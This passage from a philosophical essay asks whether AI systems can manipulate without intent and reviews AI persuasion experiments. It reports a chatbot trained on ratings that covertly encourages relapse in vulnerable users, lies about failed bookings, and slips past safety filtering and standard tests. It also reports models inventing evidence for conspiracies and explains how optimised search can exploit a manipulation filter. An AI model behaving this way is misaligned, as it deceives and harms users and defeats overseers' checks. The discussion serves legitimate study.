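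Parmer also argues that because people constantly complain of manipulation as such, Gibert needs to explain why they get the complaint wrong. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and he thinks it will be very hard to find one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

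The charge is a little harsh, because many people have reasons unconnected with this debate for believing in a right not to be misled. Ms Jackson is a harder case for Gibert. Her doctor told her the truth and withdrew no treatment he had planned to give. Gibert could appeal to a patient's right to make an informed decision, but "10% do not survive" is exactly as informative as "90% survive". If the first statement infringed Ms Jackson's right, it must have done so through its effect on her reasoning, and that brings back the explanation Gibert wanted to replace.

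Renzo criticises Gibert in a 2025 article, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*. NUS Law's announcement of his lecture of the same title describes his strategy. He works out how autonomous people should ideally exercise their agency, then argues that manipulation interferes with that process in a distinctive way, which we can't reduce to deception or coercion. In another 2025 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says this interference is wrong because the manipulator takes over the target's ability to act for reasons and makes it serve the manipulator's ends, which is a special way of using someone as a means. On this account, Ms Jackson has a complaint without having lost anything else she had a right to. Her doctor needed her to weigh the risk and decide, and he arranged for her to decide in his favour.

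Gibert could answer that the rights she has in mind include a right not to be used in this way. But a right against having others turn your reasoning to their own purposes is very close to a right against manipulation. As Parmer observes, we can't settle what rights we have against interference without asking what manipulation is, since those rights may include a right against manipulation.

Gibert's argument also gives a sceptic less support than they might hope. The Reductive View, as Parmer quotes it, applies to influence on someone's practical reasoning "though not by providing additional reasons", so Gibert has to separate giving reasons from other kinds of influence before she can ask which rights are at stake. Her formula leaves out Gorin's false friend, who gives you only good reasons for two months. If he wrongs you during that time, Gibert needs another explanation of how.

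## Whether an AI system can manipulate without intending to

The false friend gives you good advice for two months, and the only sinister thing about him is the lie he plans to tell. A chatbot could give you the same advice without planning anything. Most accounts of manipulation, including those of Susser and colleagues, Noggle, and Renzo, would be hard to apply to the chatbot because they depend on what the influencer has in mind. Even *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper on testing language models, defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" someone's capacity to reason.

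A language model may have no intentions, and if it has some, there is no agreed way to find out what they are. Sceptics can use this against the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. If machines can manipulate without intending anything, then perhaps anything that sways people irrationally can manipulate them, even a gloomy sky. But if manipulation requires intention, a machine with no intentions could treat someone exactly as Iago treated Othello without manipulating them. The distinction would then be no help with the systems that worry people most.

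### People who manipulate without meaning to

The same difficulty arises for people. Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but adds that she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. Baron finds the apology strange. Jongepier and Klenk use her example to introduce the general requirement that manipulators must be able to form intentions and act on them. Some philosophers also require a specific intention. Noggle, for example, says that manipulators try to make people fall short of an ideal.

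Baron requires less than Noggle does, only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she adds that the manipulator need not be aware of the aim. Mike, who made Janice feel guilty until she cancelled her trip, fits this description well.

Kate Manne thinks people can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Her example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Manne even suggests that people can manipulate while consciously intending not to, like Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries hard to stop and can't. If manipulation required conscious intention, Joan would not be manipulating anyone, but it would also be hard to say that small children manipulate their parents,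 or that someone manipulates out of habit.

These cases show that manipulators need not know what they are doing, but not that they can manipulate without any aim. Joan presumably wants, at some level, her relatives to feel guilty, and an unconscious motive still counts as an aim. So a chatbot would not have to realise that it was manipulating anyone, but on Baron's view it would still need to have an aim.

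### A chatbot that learned from ratings

Companies can ask users to rate a chatbot's answers and then train it on the ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this process. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the ratings that those users would give, and further training made popular kinds of response more likely. There were four kinds of conversation:

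- A user tells a chatbot therapist that he badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice.
- A user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that he can't see.
- A user asks a political question that gives away his own opinion.

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use, leaving out the dangers when undecided users asked for advice, and telling travellers that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in that weather. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views.

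Few real patients would reward a therapist for encouraging them to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement to relapse. The others were independent and preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them to relapse while still advising everyone else properly. It did this even when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

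Behaviour this selective is easy to miss. If 2% of users get harmful advice, a tester who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of it. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The chatbot's scores on the standard tests still improved, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer people away from booking instead.

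Williams and colleagues used simulated users and fairly small models, of at most 27 billion parameters, and chose situations in which they expected trouble. Real users might be harder to exploit, or give the model fewer clues about who is vulnerable. But the experiments show how a company that only wanted satisfied users could end up with a chatbot that exploits some of them. If a human therapist encouraged only his most dependent patients to take drugs, because they would think well of him for it, we would readily call him manipulative.

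One might look for the chatbot's intentions in its reasoning, which the researchers had a trained model write out on a private scratchpad before it answered. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, though it was often willing to deceive him for his supposed benefit. In rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. If we took the usual justifications at face value, Noggle's choice of the influencer's standard would sometimes clear the chatbot of manipulation, as it clears a sincere preacher. But Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers. They suspect that training taught the model to rationalise whatever earned high ratings.

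### Denying that machines can manipulate

The simplest response is to keep the intention requirement and say that the chatbot did not manipulate anyone. Sven Nyholm discusses this view in a 2022 chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection and compares it to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. He thinks it goes too far if it denies machines any agency. A self-driving car, for example, travels in a goal-directed way. But he says no current machine can act for moral reasons or bear responsibility for what it does. Baron considers manipulativeness a vice, and it would be odd to attribute a vice to something that cannot be responsible.

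This is a good reason not to blame the chatbot, but a weaker reason to deny that the user was manipulated, because we can ask what happened to him without asking whom to blame. Suppose the company sincerely wanted its chatbot to give good advice. Then nobody intended to encourage the user's relapse, and if manipulation requires intention, he wasn't manipulated. But he wasn't rationally persuaded either, and this wasn't an accident like slipping on ice, since the chatbot treated similar users the same way, and did so because it worked.

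### Dropping the requirement without letting everything in

Other philosophers define manipulation by the influence itself. Barnhill's definition, for example, does not mention what the manipulator is thinking. Allen Wood accepts that manipulation can happen without a person doing it, and thinks that advertising as an institution works this way. On these views, the chatbot would easily count as manipulating.

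In *Manipulative machines* (2022), another chapter of the same collection, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues show why this view counts too much as manipulation. Jane has been superstitious about cracks in the pavement since childhood. One day she mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief, a pointless desire and an unwarranted fear, but it would be absurd to say that it manipulated her. A second example shows that this isn't only because mud is lifeless. Daniel has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. He sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner and is overcome by a desire to buy alcohol, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

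Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a behaviour or feature manipulates people only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to influence them in the relevant way. The mud's resemblance to a crack frightens pedestrians, and the stranger's appearance makes Daniel want a drink, but these effects don't explain why the mud and the stranger look as they do. Joan's generosity, however, probably persists partly because it makes her relatives feel guilty. The chatbot also meets the condition. It encourages dependent users because doing so led them to give it high ratings during training.

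This is the defender's best answer to the worry about the gloomy sky. She can drop intention without counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, because the effects of most such influences don't explain why they occur. A doctor who mentions the survival rate first out of habit doesn't meet the condition, but she would if she did it to fill her operating list.

However, this condition doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because persuasion can meet it too. A climate scientist may use a graph because it tends to convince people, and a chatbot might learn to give sound arguments because users like them. Pepp and colleagues offer the condition only as a necessary one, to be combined with an account of what makes the influence itself manipulative. A defender of the distinction still needs something like faulty beliefs or distorted reasons to explain why the encouragement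 is manipulative and the graph isn't.

Imitation is a harder case for the condition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour from its training data, which includes novels. Suppose a chatbot tells a user who wants to log off, "After everything I've done for you?" It may produce this line because jilted lovers in fiction talk that way, not because the line has ever kept anyone online. The condition then seems not to be met, although the user may feel just as guilty. Perhaps we should say that the chatbot is repeating a manipulative line without manipulating anyone, like a parrot that has learned an insult. But if users stay longer after reading the line, and the company trains the chatbot on how long they stay, it will soon be producing the line because it keeps them online.

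### Speaking loosely

Someone who still thinks that only beings with minds can manipulate might allow us to use the word loosely. We say that a thermometer tells us the temperature, for example, but we don't mean that it has a mind. Pepp and colleagues suggest that talk of manipulative machines might similarly help us predict what they will do, or open them to criticism and regulation, but add that it might not help at all.

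They prefer a bolder option, which draws on Sally Haslanger's work on improving concepts. We can ask what we need a concept of manipulation for, and adopt the version that serves this purpose best. One purpose is to prevent harmful influence. For that, it makes much more sense to look for things that keep influencing people badly because the influence works than to look for streaks of mud, each of which might frighten a single pedestrian once. On this approach, we should count the chatbot as a manipulator even if our present concept excludes it.

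Nyholm defends a more cautious position. He thinks machines can influence people in "manipulation-like" ways, much as a robot can have emotion-like facial expressions without feeling anything. He also thinks machines can belong to human–machine teams that manipulate. People design a system, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it, so even when it runs by itself it still helps them achieve their goals.

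The team idea fits Uber's messages to its drivers, since the company wants the result the messages produce. It fits the therapy chatbot less well if no human on the team wants anyone to relapse. Nyholm could reply that the humans want high ratings, which the chatbot obtains. The term "manipulation-like" also needs more explanation, because things can be alike in many ways. The mud is a little like Iago, since both cause false beliefs, but the chatbot is like him in a more important way, because its influence occurs due to the effect it has.

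Whether a chatbot gives dependent users different advice because that advice earns better ratings doesn't depend on whether we choose to apply the word "manipulation" to machines. The trained model did this, and the original model did not. This difference gives us a reply to the sceptic, who might object that a line we can redraw whenever we want to regulate something is not a principled one.

### Carelessness in machines and their makers

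Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness about reasons is hard to apply to machines, because we call people careless when they could have taken care and didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, on this approach, a technology manipulates to the extent that it operates without displaying any concern for how its influence works. A chatbot trained only to please its users seems to meet that condition, but if lacking concern were enough for carelessness, mud would be careless too. We could restrict the account to things whose behaviour depends on how well it influences people, though that is close to the condition that Pepp and colleagues proposed.

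In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts with the victim instead. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would still be the result of manipulation, so it cannot matter what Iago is made of. If Othello had suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that people are manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour "in the relevant sense", and that technology can be a source of injustice whether or not it has intentions.

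This allows us to say that the chatbot's user was manipulated without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. But it then matters a great deal what "the relevant sense" means. If a landlord illegally evicts a tenant and the tenant starts drinking in despair, an injustice explains the drinking, but the landlord has not manipulated the tenant. Klenk has to exclude this case, most obviously by requiring that the injustice lie in how someone or something influenced the tenant's thinking. That brings back the question of which influences are manipulative.

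The remaining suggestion, discussed in the encyclopedia, is that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This fits Baron's combination of intent and recklessness, since a company may be determined to keep its users happy but give little thought to how it does so. A company that knew of Williams and colleagues' results could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

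Carelessness by designers explains blame better than it explains manipulation. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots that encourage dependent users to take drugs. One company tested its chatbot thoroughly and found nothing, while the other didn't test at all. We should blame the company that didn't test more, but it would be strange to say that only its users were manipulated. This is compatible with Carroll and colleagues' view that talking about the intent of AI systems does not absolve designers of responsibility for making the systems safe.

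### Four things to look for

Anyone investigating a real chatbot needs to know what evidence to collect. Carroll and colleagues propose four dimensions on which definitions of AI manipulation can differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. We can represent this with a diagram of causes and effects. There is an incentive to control something if a path runs through it from the system's action to its reward. For the booking assistant, one such path is:

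message → traveller's belief that he has a ticket → rating

An incentive does not guarantee that the system will act on it, since training may never happen upon the behaviour in question.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. They discuss several ways to make this precise. Hal Ashton's simplest definition, for example, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. It is hard to check whether a language model foresaw anything, because any representation it has of the world is hidden in its internal workings.

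*Covertness* is the degree to which someone is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because they regard open influence as either persuasion or coercion. Wilson's relapse counts against that view. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their framework to legislation, treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes misleads.

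*Harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. That comparison is difficult because people change anyway, often for the better. To tell whether a news app harmed someone by making her more left-wing, we need to know how her views would have developed without it, and perhaps whether the change was bad.

The table applies the four dimensions to some simple cases.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
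|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained assistant tells a traveller that a failed booking succeeded | Yes | Unclear: it does this regularly, but may not plan it | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant produces the same message once, by chance, early in training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A maths program chooses exercises that help a pupil learn | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No |
| Mud frightens Jane | No | No | Yes | Slight |

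The chance message shows why Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to leave intent out. A definition that used only the other three dimensions would count it as manipulation, although it was a fluke. But Pepp and colleagues' condition also excludes it, since the message's effect on travellers doesn't explain why it occurred. An investigator can test for such an explanation without knowing whether the assistant plans. She can compare the model before and after training, or change which messages earn high ratings and see whether a newly trained model behaves differently.

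More recent work by Google DeepMind researchers also avoids the question of intent. They separate a model's propensity to manipulate, measured by counting manipulative cues in its messages, from its efficacy, measured by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. They treat the cues as evidence that the process is harmful, even if nobody changes their mind. In their experiments, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success. Their definition includes the word "deliberately", but they can count cues such as guilt trips without deciding whether the model deliberates.

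However, their experiments do not test manipulation that nobody intends. They gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative cues, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. In both conditions a person had chosen the goal, whereas the therapy chatbot's selective encouragement emerged from training.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) drops the requirement that manipulation be deliberate and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from him. This definition covers the therapy chatbot if we count high ratings as its objective. It would not cover a chatbot that told its user, "I'm trying to get you to rate me well," and then flattered him until he did.

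### Intention in the law

Lawmakers have faced a similar choice about whether to require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices do not require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as important evidence, and it can be hard to establish when an algorithm wrote the advertisement.

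The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

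Because an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that providers need not have intended significant harm. But "purposefully" still applies to the technique, and it is not obvious whose purpose counts when a chatbot has learned the technique from ratings. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses the draft law, recommends Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent, under which a technique is purposeful if it belongs to a systematic pattern that serves some outcome, and incidental if it occurs by chance.

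The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place lawful persuasion outside the prohibition. They associate persuasion with openness, accurate information and respect for people's ability to choose. These ideas also appear in the philosophical accounts and raise the same problems here, since Adams was open with Wilson and the doctor's survival rate was accurate.

The therapy chatbot would be a strong candidate for the prohibition because it systematically encouraged vulnerable users to use drugs, which can easily cause significant harm. The booking assistant is a weaker candidate, even though it told users something plainly false. A traveller who learns at the airport that he has no ticket has a good complaint against the company, but a missed holiday may not be significant harm. The Google DeepMind researchers count smaller harms than the Act does, partly because a small harm to each user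 can add up to a large one across a society.

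## How the replies fare against AI systems trained to persuade

The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage relapses had only simulated users. Other researchers have measured how far AI systems can change real people's minds. Most of them call any successful influence "persuasion", so a large effect doesn't show whether the system gave people reasons or manipulated them. The replies to the sceptic ought to help us decide which it did.

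### How far AI moves people, and how accurately

The best-known early result was encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which side to take. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The study covered 707 issues and varied the size of the model, how much information it had about the participant, and which of eight strategies it followed, such as telling stories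 or appealing to the participant's moral values.

The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Models that followed it moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. In general, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it changed people's minds.

About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the most effective models and prompts tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. So it made roughly twice as many accurate claims and four times as many inaccurate ones. The researchers estimated that the most effective combination of model, training and prompt would move people's views by 15.9 points and that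 nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

In an election study by Lin and colleagues (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, but Scientific American reports that the largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to the facts.

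*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. An AI also raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity.

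The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. This cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

What the listeners noticed matters more for the dispute with the sceptic than who won. The total number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

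### Knowing that an AI wants to change your mind

According to the hidden influence account, people can allow for an influence once they are aware of it. But Nature Asia points out that the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. This need not count against the account, because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for Harris can still decide that it has made a good point about taxes.

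Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum worried most about hidden influence tailored to one person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So tailoring does not seem to be the main thing users of these systems need to know about.

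There may be more need to know how a system chose its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a given reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would work best. This made the chatbot an optimised persuader, a system whose messages are selected or trained by how well they change beliefs or behaviour. For open-source models, this selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

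A woman might ask such a chatbot whether a new bypass would reduce traffic in her town. It writes twelve drafts and shows her the only one that doesn't mention that the forecasts conflict. She may know that the chatbot is an AI funded by a construction firm that wants the bypass. But she doesn't know that it discarded more candid drafts because they were less likely to convince her.

Earlier experiments found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but warning people that an AI may be selective seems to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans who talked about politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they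 may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

This is some of the best evidence for the hidden influence account. Knowing roughly how the influence worked helped people resist it, and knowing its exact aim added little. But the warning didn't identify which claims to doubt. If the AI gave a participant good reasons, and the warning led her to change her mind half as much, the warning may have made her resist an argument she should have accepted. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find out how to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

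Warnings also seem to work less well when chatbots promote products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 participants. When chatbots were instructed to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a traditional search page. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the promoting chatbots noticed any bias. In another condition, participants read an explicit warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted items, but the researchers concluded that such disclosures appear insufficient. Perhaps people resist persuasion more when it concerns their political opinions than when it concerns which product to choose.

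A persuader can influence even people who know exactly how it selects its messages. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that covers listeners who fully anticipate the sender's motives. Suppose 30 of a town's 100 houses are suitable for a heat pump, and owners will buy one if there is at least a 50% chance that their house is suitable. A company's chatbot offers a test that all 30 suitable houses pass, along with 30 of the other 70, and it publishes these figures. An owner whose house passes has a 30 in 60 chance that it is suitable, so she buys. The company sells 60 heat pumps, but would have sold only 30 with a perfect test.

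This owner has no false beliefs, and nobody has hidden anything from her. She could reasonably want a stricter test, but it is hard to say that the chatbot manipulated her on either the hidden influence or the trickery account. Real users are rarely in her position, because they don't know how often a chatbot would have said the same thing if the truth had been different.

### True claims that mislead

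The experiments on conspiracy theories let researchers compare what an AI told people with what the evidence supported. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, the model was a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers measured belief on a 0–100 scale.

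| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The trickery account applies easily to the first two versions. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard model gave him invented evidence, and his confidence rose to 99%. His confidence fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

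In the third version, telling the model to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations it did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. But in the other conversations it still strengthened people's belief, mostly with true claims. Even in the quarter of this version's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

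Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how models with a goal distort true information, builds on earlier research on how people palter. The Good Men Project quotes Rand, a co-author of several of these studies, as saying that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Suppose a council is thinking of closing a street to cars. There are 20 relevant findings, all true and equally important. Eight favour closing the street and 12 favour keeping it open. A chatbot arguing for the closure tells a resident only the first eight. A rival chatbot tells her neighbour only eight of the other 12. Unless they allow for this selection, both will think the evidence is more one-sided than it is, and the resident will probably conclude, wrongly, that the street should be closed.

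Noggle's trickery account can explain what went wrong, because its ideal for belief includes paying attention to everything relevant. It only needs the objective version of its standard here, since the chatbot may have no opinion about how confident the resident should be.

All advocates choose their facts, but selective truth from a chatbot is more likely to trick people than the same selection from someone they recognise as a campaigner. If a campaigner with a badge and a clipboard gave the resident the same eight findings, she would probably assume that there was another side, and few people would say that he had tricked her. People also use chatbots for recipes and homework, so they may not notice when one starts to campaign. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants found the model that argued for conspiracy theories no more biased than the one that argued against them,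 and they thought its arguments were better.

### Would it have argued as well for the other side?

An influence tracks reasons if the influencer would not have used it on someone who had no reason to respond. A system rewarded only for changing minds seems certain to fail this test, since it gets the same reward whether or not the people it convinces are right. If its owner had assigned it the opposite view, the same training would have optimized it to persuade people of that view.

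A system trained only to persuade might still influence people through good reasons. If listeners accepted only good arguments, the system would have to give them good arguments to change their minds, and it would do badly whenever it defended something false.

But the participants in these experiments were not so demanding. A fact-check classified 91% of their conspiracy theories as false, yet the standard GPT-4o was on average about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. The truth had some advantage, because the model without safeguards shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory and only 7% when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues told their models which side to take and did not train them on the results, so the experiments only show that a system trained to change minds could succeed when arguing for falsehoods.

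A critic might say that debaters fail the test too, since the world champions could presumably have argued either side of most issues, yet we don't usually accuse debaters of manipulating the audience. One difference is that the audience at a debate knows the speakers are arguing assigned positions, and each speaker has a strong incentive to mention what the other left out. The debate as a whole can therefore track reasons even if neither speaker does. When a chatbot talks to a voter alone for 14 minutes, nobody is there to correct it. The conversation would be less objectionable if the voter then talked to an equally capable chatbot on the other side.

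Developers could also change the reward. Suppose the chatbot that supports closing the street has three possible replies. Reply A contains three invented statistics. Reply B is accurate but leaves out a finding that would change the resident's mind, and reply C is accurate and includes it. The table shows each reply's score under three reward schemes, all of which start from the predicted change in the resident's opinion.

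| Reply | Change in opinion only | Minus 2 for each false claim | Also minus 8 for leaving out a decisive finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented statistics, decisive finding left out | 12 | 6 | −2 |
| B: accurate, decisive finding left out | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C: accurate and complete | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first scheme favours lying, and the second favours paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Only the third favours the reply that helps the resident judge for herself. Adding accuracy to the reward therefore stops the system from inventing evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the system's influence depends on the strength of the reasons it gives.

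Requiring accuracy may still help a good deal, because there are usually fewer true facts in favour of a false view. Before Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories was 92% as large as its effect when debunking them. Afterwards it was 41%. In their fourth experiment, they allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence, and three did so freely. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in these theories fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 would not have argued as well for the opposite view, because it mostly refused to argue for the theories.

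The third reward scheme is hard to apply to politics, since someone has to decide which findings are decisive, and a developer who did so could build in her own opinions. It might be better to reward the chatbot only for changes of mind that last after a conversation with a capable opponent. The developer would only have to make sure the opponent was good at finding what the chatbot had left out, and she could do that without knowing whether the street should be closed.

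### What happens when a system searches for borderline messages

The reply to the vagueness objection was that clear cases of persuasion and manipulation remain clear even if we cannot classify the cases in between. This is sound, but it may be less useful against an AI system trained to persuade.

Suppose a chatbot can choose from 1,000 messages. Informed people would agree that 600 of them are persuasion and 350 are manipulation, and would be unable to settle the remaining 50. The developer wants to be fair, so she installs a filter that blocks only what is clearly manipulation. Then:

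1. The filter leaves 650 messages, of which 50 are borderline.
2. The borderline messages change more minds than any of the 600 that are clearly persuasion.
3. The chatbot always sends the permitted message that will change the most minds.
4. So the chatbot sends a borderline message every time.

A person who picked a permitted message at random would pick a borderline one about one time in 13. The chatbot picks a borderline message every time, even though the filter works perfectly and everyone agrees about the 950 clear cases. If it searched less thoroughly, drafting 12 permitted messages at random and sending the most effective one, it would send a borderline message about 62% of the time, or about 80% with 20 drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 drafts in one study and 20 in another, though without a filter of this kind.

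The argument is that this could happen; nobody observed it in these experiments. It applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, to the filter's verdict. A verdict of "not clearly manipulation" is a fairly good sign that a message is acceptable when a person wrote it for ordinary reasons, but a poor sign when a system has searched for the most effective message the filter will let through.

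The sceptic's conclusion still doesn't follow. The 600 messages do differ from the 350, and the filter is useful because it blocks the worst ones. But defenders of the distinction may have assumed that we can tolerate unsettled cases because we seldom meet them. A person who talks to this chatbot would meet only unsettled cases. Each message might be only slightly objectionable, but the chatbot could send millions of them.

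The second step is the most open to doubt, because manipulative messages may not be the most effective. In the Google DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's messages about public policy contained manipulative cues when researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Yet those instructions did not make it significantly better at changing minds about policy. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely when it maligned a group of people. If clear persuasion works best, a system that searches for the most effective message will choose it, and the filter will make little difference.

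Telling GPT-4o to be accurate provides a partial real-life parallel. The instruction removed most of the lies, and much of the remaining influence came from selective truth, which is harder to classify. But the remaining influence was also much weaker, so restricting the worst messages was worthwhile even though the model still misled in another way.

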